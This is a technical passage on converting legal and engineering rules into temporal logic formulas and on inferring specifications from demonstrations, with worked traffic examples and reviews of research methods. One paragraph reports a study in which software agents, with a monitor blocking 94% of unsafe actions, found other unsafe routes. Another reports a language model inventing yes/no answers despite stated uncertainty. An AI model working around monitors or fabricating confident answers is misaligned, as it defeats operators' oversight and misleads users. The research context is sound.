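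These measures suit summaries, where one wrong word seldom ruins the whole. In a specification it often does. Take an invented rule that a car must clear the lane within five seconds of hearing a siren behind it:

always (siren → eventually[0,5] clear)

The table compares it with three other formulas, counting each operator, time interval and predicate as one word. In both test traces, the car detects the siren only at second 0. It clears the lane at second 3 in one trace and at second 20 in the other, and stays clear afterwards.

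| Formula | Word overlap | Equivalent to the reference | Clear at second 3 | Clear at second 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.00 | yes | satisfied | broken |
| always (siren → eventually[0,5] not clear) | 0.92 | no | satisfied | satisfied |
| always (siren → eventually[0,50] clear) | 0.83 | no | satisfied | satisfied |
| not eventually (siren and always[0,5] not clear) | 0.71 | yes | satisfied | broken |

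The formula with a stray "not" scores highest of the three, followed by the one with a time limit ten times too long. The correct formula scores lowest because it expresses the same meaning with different operators. BERTScore would probably handle the time limit no better, since "5 seconds" and "50 seconds" appear in much the same contexts. Jian and colleagues score duties and prohibitions separately, which avoids the crudest error of this kind, a ban that turns into a duty. A negation inside a condition, or a wrong number, can still go undetected.

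The exact alternative is to check whether two formulas are logically equivalent, meaning that every possible trace satisfies both or neither. A program can decide this for linear temporal logic. But the result is only yes or no, so a formula with one wrong time limit gets the same result as one that is entirely wrong. Both formulas also have to use the same predicates. If one uses "clear" and the other "out of lane", the program treats them as unrelated until someone matches them up.

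Agreement on test traces is easier to compute and shows where two formulas differ. It works with any specification that can be run, including Prolog rules, but it reveals only the differences that appear on the chosen traces. If the only test had been the car that clears the lane at second 3, all four formulas would have passed.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, provide unusually clear evidence of how much the choice of score matters. They translate engineering requirements, not law, into signal temporal logic. A requirement to be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more within half an hour, for example, becomes:

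eventually[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89)

Language models tend to make mistakes in such conversions, so Ye and colleagues let theirs call small conventional programs to handle durations, units and arithmetic. They trained a model with four billion parameters, which a company can run on its own hardware without sending confidential requirements elsewhere. The training method rewarded correct intermediate steps, but gave less reward if the final formula was wrong and none for any step after the first mistake.

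Their benchmark contains 28,880 pairs of requirements and formulas in English and Chinese. A strict program compared each answer with the reference, ignoring only harmless differences such as the order of terms joined by "and". People then judged whether the formulas had the right meaning, for 100 randomly chosen cases in each language:

| Model | English, strict match | English, judged by people | Chinese, strict match | Chinese, judged by people |
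|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

The specially trained model scores far higher than two much larger general-purpose models on the strict match, but it has no lead when people judge the meaning. Training had mainly taught it to write formulas in the benchmark's preferred form. On about 200 requirements that people had written without templates, the strict scores were also close, at 0.54 for ReasonSTL, 0.53 for Claude and 0.51 for DeepSeek. A small model that matches one fifty or more times its size is still useful to a company that can't send its requirements elsewhere.

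All three models got the meaning wrong about half the time, on sentences that should be easier to translate than law. For most of the benchmark, Ye and colleagues generated the formula first and then had a language model express it in English or Chinese, so each of those sentences had a single definite meaning, which a statute may not have. Newer general-purpose models may well do better, but showing that would require comparing the meaning of their translations with the intended meaning.

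### Checking drafts against a safety rule

All these scores require a reference answer, which nobody has for a new provision. Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, check each draft against a fixed safety rule instead. Their system, AutoSafeLTL, uses GPT-4 to translate a route description, such as "turn right onto Maple Street", into a formula. A program then checks whether every trace the draft allows also satisfies the safety rule, a test called language inclusion. If a trace breaks the rule, one language model explains the problem and another revises the draft, for up to 25 rounds.

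Of 50 first drafts, 49 violated the safety rule. None of the final formulas did, after an average of six rounds, but this is guaranteed because the system withholds a formula until it passes. Only 36 of the 50 tasks produced any output. In the other 14, the tools crashed, the rounds ran out or no compliant formula existed.

In the paper's own example, the first draft required the car to go straight for 200 m, but the final version requires it either to go straight for 200 m at some point or never to do so. Every trace satisfies the final version, so it no longer enforces the instruction. Li and colleagues report that 88% of the final formulas were consistent with the instructions, and they attribute the remaining deviations to safety changes and simplification.

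The safety rule in the example is stranger still. It has this form:

if always (*condition*), then always (going straight for 1 km and arriving at the destination)

A parked car meets the condition because it is neither turning right nor driving straight, so the rule requires it to be arriving at its destination at every moment. This requirement has no obvious safety purpose, so the 49 violations are weak evidence about how safe the first drafts were. The final formula, as printed, doesn't comply either, because a car that stays parked with its destination on the left satisfies the formula but breaks the rule. Either the printed versions differ from those used in the experiment, or the check did not make the intended comparison.

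Language inclusion can still give a guarantee that no similarity score can. But the guarantee is only as good as the safety rule, which Li and colleagues assume someone has already written. The check also detects only drafts that allow too much, so a draft that allows nothing would pass.

### Rules for software agents

Software agents that issue refunds or open patient records also leave traces, as logs of their tool calls. Some predicates are much easier to define on these logs than on driving data. "Verify the customer's identity before opening the account" becomes "always, if the agent opens an account, then once identity verified", and the log records both events exactly, without sensor noise or disputes about a vehicle's position.

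The rules come from privacy law, regulation of sectors such as health care, and company policy. Like traffic law, privacy law mixes precise and vague terms. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A model can copy the 72 hours into metric temporal logic, but "aware", "feasible" and "unlikely" need the same sort of decision as "sufficient distance". Company policies are easier in one respect, because the company can reword ambiguous sentences.

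*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on language models, and calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. Only eight of the 38 studies were mainly about specification. The survey sorts these into translation of general requirements, planning languages, and training a model to follow written principles. It has no category for extracting rules from a regulation or policy manual.

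The survey undercounts such work. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September 2026 as a quality check, they found ten earlier studies that they had missed. Two of these, GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, use one language model to check another agent's actions against written requirements. ShieldAgent extracts its rules from policy documents, so it belongs in the area where the survey found the fewest studies. The researchers also rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims.

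Correct rules for individual actions may not enforce what a policy's author intended. The survey describes a study of agents that carry out customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated this study, but it suggests that a translator should look for rules about the whole task as well as single steps. For example, a refund policy that caps each payment at €100 probably also means that an agent should not make five €100 payments for the same order.

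### Translating the same text several times

Running a translation repeatedly and comparing the results is an easy safeguard for any of these fields. TR2MTL runs its model five times on each rule and keeps the most common answer. If each run were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, at least three of the five runs would agree on the right answer about 84% of the time. But translation errors are seldom independent, because every run starts from the same sentence and prompt. For example, if all five runs split Rule 175 at the full stop, they would produce the same contradiction, and the vote would not catch it.

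Differences between runs may be more useful than the vote. If two translations of a provision are not equivalent, a program can often produce a trace that satisfies one and violates the other, such as one in which a car encounters an amber light 5 m from the stop line. A lawyer can then say whether the car should have stopped, without knowing temporal logic.

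## Inferring a specification from demonstrations

When there is no written rule to translate, engineers have to work from recordings of skilled people. Specification inference takes a set of traces, sometimes labelled good or bad, and computes a formula that explains them. If the traces are labelled, the usual requirement is that every good trace satisfies the formula and every bad one violates it.

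### Formulas, policies and rewards

Engineers more often use demonstrations to train a program that imitates the demonstrator than to infer a specification. Such a program can steer a car, but it can't judge whether another car's drive was acceptable. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) point out in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that human apprentices can tell whether a job has been done properly long before they can do it themselves. A system with a specification of acceptable behavior can also try methods that nobody demonstrated.

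Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a numerical reward for each state, chosen so that the demonstrators' behaviour earns close to the highest possible total. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can fail. In its example, a simulated robot on a grid of coloured tiles has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. A reward learned from demonstrations produced the right behaviour on the original grid, but after the researchers removed one charging tile, the route with the highest total reward led through the lava.

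The formula "never on lava, and eventually on a charging tile" still describes the task after the tiles move. Formulas can also express requirements that depend on the past, such as drying off before recharging, whereas a reward usually depends only on the current state. Two formulas can be joined with "and", but adding two rewards requires deciding how much of one is worth a unit of the other. One advantage of rewards is that they can directly express goals such as "run as fast as possible".

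### Searching for the smallest formula

A program can easily find a consistent formula if length doesn't matter. For each good trace, it can describe the first moment at which the trace differs from each bad one, then join the descriptions with "or". But such a formula only restates the recordings. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) therefore search for the smallest consistent LTL formula, measured by the number of distinct subformulas. "Not in junction, until standing at line" has four: "in junction", "not in junction", "standing at line" and the whole formula.

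For a given size *n*, their program turns the search into a satisfiability problem, a long expression in true-or-false variables. A SAT solver either finds values that make the expression true or proves that none exist. There are three kinds of variable:

- *Labels* record which operator or predicate stands at each of the *n* places in the formula.
- *Links* record which other places each operator applies to.
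- *Truth values* record, for every place in the formula and every moment of every trace, whether that subformula is true at that moment.

Further conditions make the truth values follow from the labels and links. For example, if place 2 is labeled "eventually" and linked to place 1, place 2 is true at a moment exactly when place 1 is true at that moment or later. The whole formula must be true at the first moment of every good trace and false at the first moment of every bad one. The program starts with *n* = 1 and increases *n* until the solver finds a solution, then reads the formula off the labels and links.

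Take the careful driver from the stop-sign table as the good trace and a car that rolls through the empty junction as the bad one. Give the program two predicates, "standing at line" and "in junction". Neither is true of the careful driver at second 0, so no formula of size 1 works. At size 2 the solver can choose "eventually, standing at line":

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
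| Careful car: standing at line | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Careful car: eventually, standing at line | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rolling car: standing at line | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Rolling car: eventually, standing at line | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

At second 0 the formula is true of the careful car and false of the rolling one, as required. But it would also be true of a car that rolls through this junction and stops properly at the next. If someone adds that drive as a bad trace, the program has to try longer formulas. It might then return "next, next, standing at line", which has three subformulas and describes only where the careful car was standing at second 2. More good drives with different timings would rule this formula out, but the program can't return the stop rule until it tries formulas of size 4. If several formulas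 of the smallest size fit, the program has no rule for choosing among them, though it can list more than one.

Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 artificial samples. They generated random ten-step traces, sorted them into good and bad using formulas of kinds that are common in practice, and added one irrelevant predicate. The search often timed out on samples of more than about 200 traces. They also built a faster version, which runs the search on small subsets of the traces and uses the resulting formulas as yes-or-no questions in a decision tree. With its default settings, it finished all 192 samples, in 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were 1.41 times as large on average, although about 70% were as small as possible.

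Real drives are much longer than ten steps. A minute of driving recorded ten times a second has 600 steps, which is 60 times as many. The upper bound on the size of the satisfiability problem grows with the cube of the trace length, so a trace this long could enlarge the problem by up to 216,000 times as much as a ten-step trace does.

Better software can speed up the search only so far, because the problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021) established NP-hardness for restricted versions of LTL, and *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) extended the result to the full logic. Automata, the other common way to represent a learned rule, are no easier to learn. *Learning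 temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) cites a 1993 proof that, under the standard assumption that P and NP differ, no fast algorithm can guarantee an automaton even within a polynomial factor of the smallest size. These results concern the worst case, and SAT solvers often cope well with the cases that come up in practice, so engineers can expect only some searches to time out.

### Recordings with errors

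The search for an exact fit also assumes that every label and predicate value is correct. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for samples with some wrong labels. It looks for a formula that fits most of the traces, and the user sets the share it may misclassify.

A faulty sensor can instead make the trace wrong while the label is right. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) replaces each recorded trace with the set of all traces that differ from it in at most *k* predicate values. The formula has to fit at least one trace from each set, again with some tolerance for sets that it doesn't fit.

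These groups grow quickly. The stop-sign table has three predicates over seven seconds, or 21 values. That gives 22 candidates if one value may be wrong and 232 if two may be. A one-minute drive with the same predicates, recorded ten times a second, has 1,800 values and about 1.6 million candidates if two may be wrong.

In ten tests, Fahim and colleagues generated traces from a chosen formula, corrupted the traces and tried to recover the formula. The method never recovered it exactly. Four tests used an air-conditioning system with the rule "always, if the room is hot and occupied, then the air conditioning is on at the next step". In three of them, the method returned "always, if the air conditioning is on, then the room is occupied", which reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature. In another test, the method reduced "always not *x*" to "not *x*", which applies only to the first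 moment, so a speed limit learned this way would apply only at the start of a trip.

An existing method that assumes intact traces generally did worse, and Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary. The design may be part of the problem, because the solver can pick whichever candidates give the shortest formula. Accounting for sensor errors therefore also makes it easier for an oversimplified formula to fit.

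### Fitting numbers to a template

Traffic recordings contain few bad drives, and staging near-collisions to get more would be dangerous. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* notes that negative examples are hard to observe in general. Without them, the formula doesn't have to exclude any drive, so the smallest-formula search can return "if in junction, then in junction", which is true of every drive.

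Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, in *TeLEx*, avoid this by having a person write the structure of an STL formula and leave the numbers blank. A template for following distance might be:

always, time gap to the car ahead ≥ *c*

Suppose the smallest time gaps in three good drives are 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 seconds. The requirement "at least *c* seconds" is consistent with all three drives for any *c* up to 1.4. Choosing the *c* with the highest robustness would be a mistake, because a weaker requirement always leaves a larger margin. The drives satisfy "at least 0 seconds" by a larger margin than "at least 1 second", and "at least −100 seconds" by a larger margin still.

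Jha and colleagues therefore require the formula to be tight, meaning every trace satisfies it but a small change in its numbers would make at least one trace violate it. The only tight value here is 1.4, so the inferred rule is "always at least 1.4 seconds".

To find tight values efficiently, they replace robustness with a score that peaks near the boundary. For a single inequality with margin *r*, the score is:

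1 / (*r* + e^(−β*r*)) − e^(−*r*)

The curve is negative if the trace breaks the inequality, peaks just inside the boundary, and then falls as the margin grows. The constant β sets how close the peak is to the boundary. The peak lies at a margin of about 0.24 with β = 10 and about 0.05 with β = 100, so the fitted gap would be slightly below 1.4 seconds. Because the curve is smooth, an optimiser can follow its slope, which made the search 30 to 100 times faster than methods that can't use slopes.

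A single careless drive in which the gap falls to 0.6 seconds would change the rule to "always at least 0.6 seconds", however many careful drives there are, because every trace has to satisfy the formula. At 108 km/h, the required distance would drop from 42 m to 18 m. A momentary sensor fault would have the same effect. Collecting more data doesn't help, because another drive can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. An engineer could discard the few per cent of drives with the smallest gaps, but the choice of percentage would then largely determine the rule.

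The template matters as much as the numbers. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) applied TeLEx to 20 paths through a corridor with an obstacle in it, ten on each side. The researchers had to supply the templates and tried three, each of which confined the path to one or two boxes. But any box that contains paths on both sides of the obstacle also contains at least part of the obstacle, so no choice of numbers could make these templates rule out a collision. Ruling one out would require an "or" between the left side and the right. Jha's later extension of TeLEx also learns the structure, by building longer formulas out of shorter ones.

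### Probabilities over formulas

A statistical method can let many careful drives outweigh a careless one. Using probabilities also has a theoretical advantage when all the examples are good. Jha and colleagues cite a classic result that good examples alone cannot identify even fairly simple formal languages. Random draws from a probability distribution make it possible to identify them in the long run.

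Shah and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to give each formula a probability proportional to its prior times its likelihood. The prior is how plausible the formula was before anyone saw the demonstrations, and the likelihood is how probable the demonstrations would be if the formula described the task. Their formulas combine three kinds of requirement: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually be finished, and subtasks that must come before others. To draw a formula from the prior, a program includes each candidate condition and subtask with a probability of 80% and orders the subtasks at random, possibly leaving some pairs unordered.

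Each extra requirement in a formula doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the formula. If ten demonstrations all satisfy two formulas, and one formula has one more requirement than the other, the likelihood under the stricter formula is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as high. A demonstration that breaks a formula lowers the likelihood, and the researchers set the penalty so that one failure cancels the contribution of four successes.

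In their main experiment with people, six participants gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table while motion-capture cameras tracked their wrists and eight pieces of tableware. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, put each required piece in its place, and put down the large plate before the small one and the small one before the bowl. With one of the two priors tried on this task, the true specification was always among the five most probable formulas. The most probable formula from all 71 demonstrations included an extra requirement, that the fork go down before the spoon. Participants hadn't been asked to follow this order, but only four demonstrations broke it.

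The team also inferred success criteria for 24 simulated air-combat missions, in which an expert had judged whether each of three objectives was met. On missions held out from training, the method's F1 scores were 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88. Neural networks trained on the same data scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48, but they are a weak baseline because they predicted the most common outcome every time. When Shah and colleagues fitted the formulas to all 24 missions and scored them on the same missions, the F1 scores were between 0.92 and 0.96. The gap suggests that the formulas partly overfit the missions used to fit them.

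The third objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The inferred formula included that condition, but it also required shooting down 75% of the enemy aircraft and releasing weapons. Both often happened in missions with few friendly losses, but neither was part of the objective. An engineer who reads the formula can at least spot and delete such requirements, which is much harder to do in a neural network.

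### Comparing demonstrators with chance

Almost any behaviour satisfies some formulas, so a demonstration that satisfies them reveals little. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore favour formulas that demonstrators satisfy far more often than random behaviour would. Let *n* be the number of demonstrations, *p* the share that satisfy the formula and *q* the probability that random actions would satisfy it. They derive this score from the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming as little as possible about the demonstrator beyond the success rate:

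score = exp(*n* · KL), if *p* ≥ *q*, and otherwise 0

KL = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is approximately proportional to the formula's probability if all formulas were equally plausible beforehand. When every demonstration satisfies the formula, *p* is 1, KL reduces to ln(1/*q*) and the score is (1/*q*)ⁿ. For ten demonstrations:

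| Demonstrations that satisfy the formula | Random success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.5 | about 10³ |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1 | 10¹⁰ |
| 9 of 10 | 0.1 | about 4 × 10⁷ |

The first two formulas fit the demonstrations equally well, but the one that is harder to satisfy by accident scores about ten million times higher. The last row covers the careless driver. Suppose nine of ten drives keep a gap of at least 1.4 seconds and one drops to 0.6, and that random driving would keep at least 0.6 seconds half the time and at least 1.4 seconds a tenth of the time. The 1.4-second rule scores 4 × 10⁷ despite the violation, while the 0.6-second rule, which all ten drives satisfy and tight fitting would have chosen, scores only 10³.

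The random rates in this example are invented, and it isn't obvious how to get real ones. A car with random steering and pedal inputs would soon leave the road. It would then satisfy a rule about following distance by default, because it would no longer be following another car, so the rule would score low even if good drivers always obeyed it. A more sensible baseline might be a car that stays in its lane but ignores other traffic, though the results would then depend on that choice.

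Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the score on their coloured grid. The robot started with the rules that it must recharge and avoid lava, and five demonstrations were meant to teach it not to recharge while wet. The program found the right formula among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds. It used the implications between formulas to reduce the work, so it had to calculate the random success rate for only 172 of them.

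Their derivation works properly only if actions have predictable results or the demonstrator follows a fixed plan. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, extend it to demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes and then correct them, so a failed attempt can also be evidence for the task. For example, a driver who brakes early for a stop sign but slides over the line on ice breaks the rule, but the braking still suggests what the rule was.

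In one of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's examples, the only demonstration is a failed attempt to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones. The earlier score ranks the true task below "avoid red", "reach yellow" and even no task at all. Under the new score, the true task is more than three times as likely as any of these. In a larger test with 64 squares and six demonstrations, one of which failed, the true task ranked first among eight candidates. It was about 160,000 times as likely as the next candidate, which left out the lava. They list how to choose the candidates and how to set their prior probabilities as open problems.

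### Who supplies the predicates

Each of these methods relies on predicates supplied in advance. Neider and Gavran's program takes traces of true-or-false values as input. The grid robot senses the colour of each tile from a set its designers chose. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume that the predicates are known. For the air-combat test, experts had helped reduce the movements of up to 36 aircraft to eleven yes-or-no conditions.

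In traffic, that preparation is a large part of the work. For example, a search over combinations of ready-made predicates would not produce the safe-distance formula from raw positions and speeds.

TeLEx computes thresholds, but a person still has to choose which quantity they apply to. Suppose the 1.4-second gap occurred in traffic at 18 km/h, where it amounts to 7 m, and that this was also the shortest distance in the three drives. A template for distance instead of time would then produce "always at least 7 m", which allows a gap of less than a quarter of a second at 108 km/h.

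The grid and table-setting tasks are also much simpler than driving. Only the robot moves on the grid, and nobody else is using the same space at the table. On a motorway, the behaviour of several neighbouring vehicles determines which rules apply to a car. For now, it seems more practical to take the predicates and the structure of a rule from the law, as Yu and co-workers did for lane changes, and to use recordings only for the numbers.

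## Why the same demonstrations fit many specifications

Any finite set of demonstrations fits an unlimited number of rules, so demonstrations are more useful for setting the numbers in a rule than for determining its structure. A learner that returns one of these rules must select it by some criterion beyond fit to the demonstrations.

### Six drives past a stop line

Write *s* for "stopped at the line" and *e* for "enters the junction", and describe each drive second by second, with a dash where neither is true. Suppose a learner has the first three drives in this table, two good and one bad:

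| Drive | Label | no *e* until *s* | eventually *s* | next *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| –, *s*, *e* | good | true | true | true |
| –, *s*, *s*, *e* | good | true | true | true |
| –, *e* | bad | false | false | false |
| –, *e*, *s* | not yet labelled | false | true | false |
| –, –, *s*, *e* | not yet labelled | true | true | false |
| *e*, *s* | not yet labelled | false | true | true |

The intended rule is "no *e* until *s*", meaning the car must not enter before it has stopped. It fits all three labelled drives, but so do "eventually *s*" and "next *s*". Each of these has two subformulas, while the intended rule has four, so Neider and Gavran's search for the smallest formula would return one of them instead.

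The fourth drive separates the intended rule from "eventually *s*", because the car rolls through the junction and stops at the next line. The fifth separates it from "next *s*", because the car takes a second longer to reach the line. In the sixth, the car is already in the junction at the start and stops only afterwards. Both short formulas allow this and the intended rule forbids it, so labelling this one drive "bad" rules out both formulas.

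After that, no formula smaller than the intended rule fits, but "eventually, next, next *e*", which is the same size, does. It is true if the car enters the junction at second 2 or later, whether or not the car stops first. To rule out this formula, someone would have to label an example of a car rolling through at second 2.

### What recordings leave open

If every recording is a good example, a rule that permits everything fits them all. A rule that permits only the recorded drives also fits, as do many rules in between. A preference for short formulas moves a learner towards the permissive extreme, and a preference for tight ones moves it towards the restrictive extreme. Either preference may be reasonable, but it is an assumption about how the rule's author thinks, and the recordings provide no evidence for it.

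Even the score that compares demonstrators with chance needs an assumption of this kind. The version that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues first derived in 2017 gave a rule and its exact opposite the same value, so ten careful stops would have supported "don't stop" as strongly as "stop". They removed this symmetry by assuming that demonstrators do at least as well as random behaviour.

Demonstrations also cover only a limited period, while rules usually apply indefinitely. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, give the example of a trace in which *p* is true at all three recorded moments. If *p* is "headlights on", the rule might be to have them on always, at some point, or for the first three moments.

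Demonstrations may not show rare duties at all. If an ambulance comes up behind the car in one drive out of 1,000, a set of 100 recordings has about a 90% chance of containing no ambulance. Every rule about ambulances then fits the recordings, including one that tells drivers to block them. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations, because watching a robot in a workspace without lava cannot show that it has to avoid lava. Engineers can stage or simulate the rare situation, but they first have to know that it matters, which they are more likely to learn from the written rules.

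### Asking about a well-chosen drive

A program can look for drives on which its candidate specifications disagree and ask a person to judge those drives. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) does this for LTL on finite traces. Earlier methods often required the teacher to judge a whole formula and supply a counterexample if it was wrong, which is hard for someone who can't read temporal logic. In Roy and Huang's method, the teacher only has to say whether a trace is acceptable.

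The learner starts with ten labelled traces and lists every formula up to a certain size that fits them. It takes the smallest as its guess, picks another formula from the list, and searches for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. The teacher labels that trace, and the learner eliminates every formula that disagrees with the label, including one of the two. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the second without asking the teacher.

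On 20 target formulas with no restriction on the traces, the learner needed an average of 16.2 labels, including the first ten. The average rose from 10.6 for the smallest targets to 20.9 for the largest, for which the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas. This small number of labels can be enough because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities.

Another 16 targets belonged to simulated environments, such as a taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger, and the learner requested labels only for traces that could occur there. It needed 12.5 labels on average. All 80 runs ended with a formula that correctly classified every possible trace, but only 30 returned the intended formula. In the taxi world, "eventually deliver the passenger" is equivalent to "pick the passenger up and then deliver", because nobody can deliver a passenger who isn't in the taxi. If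 the environment changes, formulas that were equivalent may no longer be.

Random traces are a poor substitute for chosen ones. In a quicker version, the learner stopped if none of the three highest-ranked rival formulas yielded a question. This version produced 135 wrong formulas in the simulated environments, and testing each on 60 random runs exposed only three.

The method assumes that the intended rule is among the candidates. Roy and Huang told the learner the target's size to within one part, and their largest targets had seven parts. The German rule on safe distance has about nine parts, counted the same way, and it also needs time limits, which this logic lacks. One test run with formulas of up to eight parts took about nine seconds on average, while allowing nine parts took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory.

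*Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to real recordings, including traffic-camera videos from Tokyo and Warsaw. Its system, Quivr, learns to recognise patterns such as one car turning in behind another, and computes the numerical thresholds. It starts with two examples of the pattern and ten recordings without it, then repeatedly requests a label for the recording that divides the remaining candidate queries most evenly.

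After ten such questions, Quivr's F1 score was 0.99 or higher on 10 of 17 tasks, and after 25 it was above 0.9 on 15. For pairs of cars that stay close together in parallel lanes, the score was 1.00 with 25 chosen recordings, compared with 0.12 with 25 random ones. But on one task, a car turning into a lane that another car occupies, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.18 as more questions were answered. The true pattern needed four predicates and the search allowed only three, but this was also the case for some tasks that reached 1.00.

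### When the person answers wrongly

Almost all the answers in both studies came from programs that already had the correct rule. People make mistakes, and if a learner deletes every formula inconsistent with an answer, a single wrong answer makes it delete the intended rule, which it cannot then recover.

If errors are independent, someone who judges 99% of traces correctly has an 85% chance of judging 16 of them without a mistake. At 95% accuracy, the chance is 44%. In the Queensland overtaking experiment, people disagreed with the program on about one clear case in six. If one answer in six were wrong, the chance would be about 5%.

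Asking each question three times would catch slips, but an instructor who believes that overtaking on the left is always illegal will say so three times. A learner could instead tolerate a share of wrong labels, as Gaglione and colleagues' method does, but it would need more questions because it could no longer discard a candidate after a single answer. Roy and Huang leave handling wrong labels and testing with human users to future work.

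They did test wrong hints. Their learner can also ask questions in plain language, such as whether something required is missing. If the teacher of a delivery robot replies that every pickup must lead to a delivery, the learner can use this partial requirement either to decide which candidates to compare first or to restrict the search. Correct hints saved about two questions when they restricted the search and almost none when they only changed the order. The table shows how often the learner still found the right rule when the hint was wrong:

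| Use of the wrong hint | Unrestricted traces | Simulated environments |
|---|---|---|
| Change the order of comparison | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Search the suggested type of rule first | 74 of 100 | 43 of 80 |
| Search formulas that fit the stated requirement first | 58 of 100 | not reported |

In the last two rows, the learner widened its search only if no formula in the first group fitted the labels. A wrong formula in that group often fitted, so the learner never reached the right one. This saved two questions, which hardly seems worth that risk.

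### Comparing two drives

A person can also say which of two drives is better without judging whether either is acceptable. Neither of these learners asks for such comparisons, which are a less efficient way to find a yes-or-no rule. Someone may prefer drive X to drive Y because the braking was smoother, even though both are legal, so the preference is evidence only against formulas that allow Y and forbid X.

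If each comparison eliminates a quarter of the remaining candidates, it takes about 48 comparisons to get from a million candidates to one. Labels that halve the number each time would need 20. But a comparison tolerates mistakes better, because it eliminates the intended rule only if the person prefers a drive that breaks the rule to one that keeps it.

Comparisons are more useful than labels for learning priorities between rules, as in a rulebook, because labels don't show which of two imperfect drives is less bad.

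### Reading a reason into a detour

Sometimes the demonstrations themselves suggest bad examples. The 2021 search by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues uses these to learn a rule without asking anyone questions. Their example is again the grid robot that must recharge and avoid lava. Wind pushes it into water, and it detours to a drying tile before heading for a charger.

If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, this detour would be surprising, because a shorter route was available. The program therefore guesses that the shorter route is a bad example. It looks for a small automaton that agrees with the guess, checks which parts of the demonstration are still surprising, and guesses again. It ranks the automata by this score, where lower is better:

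score = size of the automaton + surprise

surprise = −ln(probability of the demonstrations if this were the task)

The score includes a preference for small automata, but the demonstrations can outweigh it. Given one unfinished demonstration and the rules about lava and charging, the program found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. With two complete demonstrations and no rules, its score improved sharply after 15 rounds. In both tests it learned that the robot must dry off before recharging. The automata still differed from the intended one, but the differences were impossible to detect on this grid with a planning limit of 15 steps.

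By the same reasoning, the most informative traffic recordings would be those in which a driver loses time for no visible reason. A stop at an empty junction suggests a rule, whereas a stop for crossing traffic reveals little because the driver would have stopped even without a sign. But the driver at the empty junction may have had a reason that the recording doesn't show. If she stopped to read a map, the program would infer a duty that doesn't exist.

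### Adding a description

A written description can rule out many candidate specifications before anyone looks at a demonstration. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) adds such a description to the search for the robot's rule. A language model uses the description to label particular sequences of tiles as acceptable or not, while the two demonstrations supply further conjectured examples. The search queries the model up to 32 times per round. Even with all three rules stated in the prompt, it took 5 to 15 rounds, and so up to 480 queries, to find a good automaton. Answering that many would exhaust a person, but a program can easily put them to a language model.

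The model, Mixtral-8x7B, is now long out of date, and a newer one would probably need less help with three short rules. When Mixtral had to answer yes or no, its reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but it then made up an answer. These answers added requirements that neither the text nor the demonstrations supported. Allowing "unsure" as an answer improved the results because the learner could skip the question and rely on the demonstrations instead. Human teachers should probably be allowed to answer "unsure" too.

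The description was itself ambiguous. It required a robot that visits water to visit a drying tile before a charging tile, but didn't specify whether the robot could recharge first and get wet afterwards. The model accepted that sequence after checking only that it contained a charging tile.

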